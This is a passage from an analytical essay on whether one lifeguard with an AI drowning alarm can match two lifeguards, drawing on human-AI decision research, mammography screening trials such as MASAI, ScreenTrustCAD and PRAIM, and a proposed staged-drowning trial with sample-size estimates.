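One remedy is for people to make their own judgement before they see the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The paper applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfakes.

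The rule did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of 4.45, and had a higher hit rate in each. The difference arose from the third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. People who received advice tended to stick to their first answer, and adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. The second person, judging independently, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

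The rule did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The rule would be a poor choice for a system that is wrong more often than right, as most drowning alarms are.

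The rule also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which seems to defeat the purpose of replacing one. A pool could use a narrower version. When Ana sees someone in trouble, she should go at once, whatever the system shows. When the system raises an alarm she is inclined to dismiss, a manager elsewhere in the building could also look at the live picture. If each wrongly dismissed 20% of true alarms, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would go unanswered. The alarm would then catch about 86% of emergencies in the invented pool instead of 72%. The manager would check only a few alarms a day but would need to respond within seconds.

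Another option is to show people the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Rishub Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered. At a pool, the smartwatch could show the swimmer and the location without the word "drowning". This might encourage Ana to judge for herself, but it could also make the alert seem less urgent.

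The system could also hold back alarms about swimmers the lifeguard has already reported. Ana would report a swimmer by pressing a button or blowing a whistle that the software recognises, and every true alarm would then concern someone she had overlooked. This would not remove many false alarms unless she could also mark a swimmer or a breath-holding class as safe, since she has no reason to report children who are playing. Reporting would take some of her attention, and a swimmer marked as safe could get into trouble a minute later. None of the experiments above tested such a rule, so the case for it rests on the general value of separate judgements.

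Unannounced drills address both ignored alarms and complacency. If the invented pool staged one drowning a week with a manikin, and the system detected 90% of them, the staff would hear about 23 false alarms for every true one instead of 2,400. Ana would have more reason to expect an alarm to be real. Lynxight recommends drills with the watch on the lifeguard's wrist and warns that drills held only at quiet times do not test the response in a full pool, but it cites no trial. The short audit study described earlier gives drills some support.

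The staff running the drills could sometimes switch off the alert for the manikin without telling Ana. Comparing her hit rate in those drills with her hit rate before the system arrived would measure complacency directly. About a hundred drills before and a hundred after would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30%. The drills might also reduce complacency, since the people in the 1993 simulator watched the gauges more carefully when the automation's reliability varied.

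## Tests of one person plus a model against two people

Breast-cancer screening offers large, direct comparisons between two people and a mix of people and software. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists separately examine each mammogram. A shortage of radiologists has led several programmes to try software for part of this work. A cancer that everyone misses is often found later, so researchers can count the misses, which is rarely possible at a pool.

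### A Swedish trial of 105,915 women

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results for 105,915 of them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years. They are the closest medical equivalent of a drowning that both watchers miss. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading.

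That difference could easily be due to chance. The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support only just met the criterion. The true rate with AI support could be anywhere from about a third lower to 18% higher.

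The hit rate (sensitivity) was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the higher hit rate did not come with more false alarms.

The hit rate rose by more than interval cancers fell. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review by Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found would presumably have surfaced later, or never. Finding a tumour early can still help the woman, but the hit rate also counts tumours that would never have harmed her. A pool would inflate its figures in the same way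 if it counted every swimmer a lifeguard helped as a drowning prevented.

MASAI also did not test one radiologist plus AI against two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This lowered the average number of readings per woman from 2 to about 1.1, which fits the 44% fall in workload the trial reported.

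If the software's risk scores were reasonably accurate, a large share of the cancers were among the tenth of mammograms that two radiologists examined with its help. For those women, the trial compared two people plus a model with two people. A pool could do something similar by having its system call a second lifeguard from other duties when the water became crowded. This would save staff time without leaving one lifeguard alone at the busiest moments, but it is not the substitution that the claim describes.

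### One radiologist and software in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, came closer to testing the claim. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the study, in which two radiologists and an AI system assessed every mammogram without access to one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because all three had assessed the same women, Dembrower and colleagues could work out which cancers each combination would have found.

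Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the AI missed. The AI was therefore the better partner for the first radiologist, even though alone it found slightly fewer cancers (246) than the two radiologists together.

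The radiologist and the AI also flagged 868 more mammograms than the two radiologists did, or about 79 for each additional cancer. The discussions removed most of these false alarms, and the hospital would have recalled 1,556 women instead of 1,629. But each discussion took two radiologists, so the AI replaced the second person only for the 91% of mammograms that neither it nor the first radiologist flagged.

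Dembrower and colleagues set the AI's threshold in advance, using older mammograms, so that a radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. They chose the threshold for the pair, as Sorkin and Woods recommend. The actual gain was 4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 9%. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the study.

The study cannot yet show how many cancers all three readers missed. Because every woman had all three readers, its design also cannot show which combination would have led to fewer interval cancers. The figures therefore compare what each partner added, not their joint miss rates.

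A later analysis suggests that the radiologists gave the AI's flags less weight than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to a recall for 4.6% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those that only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The AI's flags therefore led to about 1 confirmed cancer per 100, and a lone radiologist's to about 1 per 200. The investigators suspect that the radiologists mistrusted the software, but acknowledge that the signs in those mammograms may have been less obvious to a person.

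### Cancers that radiologists had missed

Other researchers have run AI on old mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers. In the studies that Ciurescu and colleagues review, AI set to flag a tenth of all mammograms flagged 41.2% of these cancers in Britain and 44.6% in Norway. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 25.0% in a study of 115,973 British mammograms.

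Across the studies that Ciurescu and colleagues pooled, AI detected about 73% of all cancers but a much smaller share of those that people had missed, so human and machine errors overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable, because some tumours were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed. A partner that catches 40% of what people miss is still valuable.

The Google study also simulated replacing the second radiologist with the software. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. When hospitals at 12 sites then ran the software on new mammograms, without using its results in anyone's care, the threshold needed resetting. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a worse case in Britain, where 48.3% of women would have been recalled at the manufacturer's recommended threshold. Local adjustment lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to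 the X-ray equipment. A pool that changed its lighting or cameras might likewise need to retest its detection system.

### An alert that waits for the radiologist

The German PRAIM study tested an alert that appears only after a person has made a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with AI support to 201,079 screened without it. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, and at least one of them used AI support in the first group, so PRAIM tested adding AI to two people.

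Detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI. These figures include a large statistical correction from unadjusted detection rates of 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues made the correction because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms that the software had already tagged as normal and switched to another viewer for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Several alternative methods gave similar results.

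Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, together suggest that AI raises detection by 22%, with a narrow margin of error. Ciurescu and colleagues still caution that differences between the radiologists who adopt AI and those who don't could produce this result even if the software itself added less.

The alert is the part most relevant to lifeguards. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning. This resembles the idea of withholding alarms about swimmers whom a lifeguard has already reported. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist had just overlooked, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Further follow-up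 is needed to learn what happened to the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

The table shows the different jobs these studies gave software. It also includes AI-STREAM, a study from South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

| Study | Radiologists with AI | Radiologists without AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One for about 90% of mammograms, two for the rest | Two | 6.4 and 5.0 |
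| ScreenTrustCAD | One, then two for any flagged mammogram | Two, then two for any flagged mammogram | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| PRAIM | Two | Two | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| AI-STREAM | One | One | 5.7 and 5.0 |

Only ScreenTrustCAD replaced the second radiologist for every first reading, and it had the smallest gain. Ciurescu and colleagues calculate an average ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55) for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advise against using this average because the three studies addressed different questions.

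### Averages over hundreds of experiments

On a wider range of tasks, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone (Hedges' g, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below). Combinations did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where it outperformed people.

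Experiments on newer, generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool these experiments, with software that repeats the process as new papers appear. In October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of a person and AI scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone.

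Only 171 of the results include the AI working alone, and the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the agents. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, but this compares different experiments, so the difference may have other explanations.

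Neither analysis compares a person plus an AI with two people, though the claim requires it. Their test is also only partly relevant to a pool, where software can't work alone because it can't pull anyone out of the water. The gain over people alone is encouraging for a lifeguard who would otherwise have no help.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but they also recalled 695 more women, most of whom did not have cancer. Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

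Giving a person an AI's opinion to weigh may not improve their performance, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists. Autor and Manyika (2025) describe the experiment in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. The AI outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, yet Agarwal and colleagues wrote that access to its predictions "does not, on average, lead to higher performance". Autor and Manyika say that accuracy declined, but the passage they quote does not support that. They report that radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure. The radiologists also had information that the AI lacked, such as medical histories, so their judgments could have complemented each other.

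In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, a flag from any reader, including the AI, automatically led to a second look, so nobody had to decide beforehand how far to trust the AI. This may explain part of the difference in results, although the two studies differ in many other ways. A pool alarm also prompts only a second look, but the lifeguard who takes it is usually the one who missed the swimmer the first time.

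### What does not carry over to a pool

A radiologist can take time over a mammogram because the image doesn't change. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that the software had marked as highly suspicious, which is longer than a submerged swimmer usually stays conscious. In Stockholm, discussing cases with a colleague kept false alarms under control, but a drowning leaves no time for that, so a lifeguard has to accept or dismiss an alarm within seconds.

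Screening alerts are also right much more often than pool alarms. In ScreenTrustCAD, 246 of the AI's 3,162 flags, or about 1 in 13, were for confirmed cancers. In the pool with three false alarms a day and one emergency every two years, 1 alarm in 2,400 was for a real emergency. Radiologists saw the AI's warnings confirmed fairly regularly and still seemed to give them less weight than a colleague's, and a lifeguard would have far less reason to trust an alarm.

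Some differences favour the camera system. A radiologist looks at every mammogram, but a lifeguard may never look at the swimmer in trouble. The Stockholm radiologists also had a median of 17 years' experience, far more than most lifeguards, so an alert may help more at a pool.

Screening programmes can check which readings were correct. A biopsy shows whether a patient with a flagged mammogram has cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that readers missed. A lifeguard who reaches a struggling child early can't know whether the child would have drowned, so researchers can get confirmed outcomes at a pool only by simulating drownings.

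In double reading, both radiologists examine every mammogram in full, while two lifeguards often divide the pool. Screening trials therefore can't show how much detection suffers when one lifeguard has to watch the whole pool.

### Two lifeguards who split the water

The pool simulation by Sharpe and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what a second lifeguard adds. When drownings lasted 30 seconds, experienced lifeguards caught 77% with 16 swimmers and 45% with 32. At these rates, two lifeguards who split a pool of 32 swimmers equally would together catch 77% of the drownings, while one watching the whole pool would catch 45%.

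The lone lifeguard misses 55% of drownings, and their detection rate is 32 percentage points below the pair's. To match the pair, an alert must therefore get the lifeguard to notice about 58% of the drownings they would otherwise miss. The table repeats the calculation for the other drowning lengths and for novices.

| Lifeguards and length of drowning | Two lifeguards, 16 swimmers each | One lifeguard, 32 swimmers | Share of misses the alert must rescue |
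|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, 10 seconds | 74% | 37% | 59% |
| Experienced, 30 seconds | 77% | 45% | 58% |
| Experienced, 90 seconds | 87% | 56% | 70% |
| Novice, 10 seconds | 65% | 5% | 63% |
| Novice, 30 seconds | 70% | 14% | 65% |
| Novice, 90 seconds | 75% | 22% | 68% |

The alert's hit rate has to be higher than these shares, because a lifeguard won't act on every alert. If Ana acts on 80% of them, the system must detect about 73% of the drownings she misses, not 58%. In ukactive's tests with swimmers in the water, the camera systems detected 82% of positions with the standard dummy and 66% with the child-sized one. If those rates applied to the drownings Ana misses, and she still acted on 80% of alerts, she and the system would catch about 81% of drownings at the higher rate, beating the two lifeguards, and about 74% at the lower rate, narrowly losing to them.

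But the system would probably do worse on the drownings Ana misses than on drownings in general, because crowding makes both miss more. If it caught only 45% of the ones she missed, which the best result above for interval cancers suggests is possible, the two would together catch 70% of drownings even if she acted on every alarm. If she also watched less carefully because of the alert, and caught 35% of drownings herself instead of 45%, the share left for the system to catch would rise from 55% to 65%.

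Two lifeguards who both watched all 32 swimmers would be easier for one lifeguard with alerts to match than two who split the pool. If their misses were unrelated, the two watching everyone would catch about 70% of the 30-second drownings. To match them, alerts would have to help a lone lifeguard catch only 45% of the drownings they would otherwise miss. On these figures, splitting the pool is the better use of two lifeguards. It also catches more of the 10-second drownings (74%, against 60% when both watch everyone) and the 90-second ones (87% against 81%).

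These numbers use a lifeguard watching 16 swimmers in a whole pool to approximate one watching half of a pool with 32 swimmers, because the simulation always spread its swimmers over the whole pool. A lifeguard who takes half the pool has half the area to scan, but the swimmers are twice as densely packed. The smaller area should help and the higher density should hurt, and the simulation can't show which matters more.

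The comparison also depends on the deadline, which the simulation set for lifeguards at ten seconds after the swimmer went under. Under that deadline, a still-body system that took the 15 seconds ISO allows would have missed every drowning, even though a lifeguard could still have reached a real swimmer in time. A fair comparison would set a later deadline for lifeguards and the system, which would probably raise the lifeguards' hit rates too.

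A second lifeguard also does things that a camera system can't. When Ana dives in after one swimmer, only the camera system is watching the other 31, and nobody is at the poolside to answer its next alarm. Someone also has to clear the pool, call an ambulance and help with first aid. Such support is a regular part of rescues. The ten experienced lifeguards in the simulation study had carried out an average of 6.1 rescues each and helped with another 5.4, for example by clearing the water. A pool could train reception staff to do some of this, but they would have to get to the poolside quickly, and the cost would reduce the saving from removing the second lifeguard.

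### A trial with staged drownings

Real drownings are too rare to use for comparing one lifeguard plus a model with two lifeguards, but researchers can stage drownings as often as they like. WIRH describes simulated drowning audits as popular in the industry, so many pools already know how to run them. Researchers have also used people instead of manikins. According to WIRH, lifeguards acted out the hazards in the beach films that Smith and colleagues used.

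The trial would randomly assign each opening session at each pool to one of two arrangements. Either two lifeguards would split the water without alerts from the model, or one lifeguard would watch all of it with alerts. Every pool would use both arrangements, so differences between pools would affect both equally. At random times, a trained swimmer would act out a drowning, or staff would lower a manikin into the water. An observer would record whether a lifeguard responded before the deadline and how long the lifeguard took to reach the victim. An extra lifeguard would stand by out of sight throughout in case a swimmer really got into trouble.

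The number of drills needed depends on the difference that the trial has to detect. For hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If two lifeguards catch 77% of staged drownings and a lifeguard with an alert catches 85%, the trial would need about 370 drills in each group. One pool running a drill a week would take 14 years to finish both groups, but 40 pools at the same rate could finish in less than five months.

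The formula assumes that the drills are independent. If each lifeguard took part in ten, the results from the same lifeguard would be correlated, because some lifeguards would do consistently better than others. With a modest correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 45% more drills, for a total of about 540 in each group.

An operator might settle for showing that the alert is not much worse than a second lifeguard, as MASAI did for AI support. If both arrangements really caught 77%, ruling out a deficit of eight percentage points would take about 430 drills in each group, and ruling out five would take about 1,100. A third group, with one lifeguard and no alert, would show how much the alert itself contributed. If a lone lifeguard catches only 45%, as in the simulation, about 35 drills with one lifeguard and 35 with two would be enough to detect the difference.

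The silent-alarm drills suggested earlier for measuring overlap would need fewer staged drownings, because the two lifeguards and the system would all watch the same ones, as the three readers did in ScreenTrustCAD. But with the alarm silent, the drills can't show whether Ana scans less when she relies on the system or how often she ignores its alerts, so the trial needs a live alert.

Frequent drills will probably make both groups more attentive than lifeguards at an ordinary pool, and the group with the alert might gain more, because drills raise the share of its alarms that are true. The researchers could vary how often drills happened and check whether the group with the alert did worse relative to the other group as drills became rarer. They would also need to count the false alarms in every session. Otherwise, the trial could favour a system so sensitive that lifeguards would stop responding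 to it once the drills ended.
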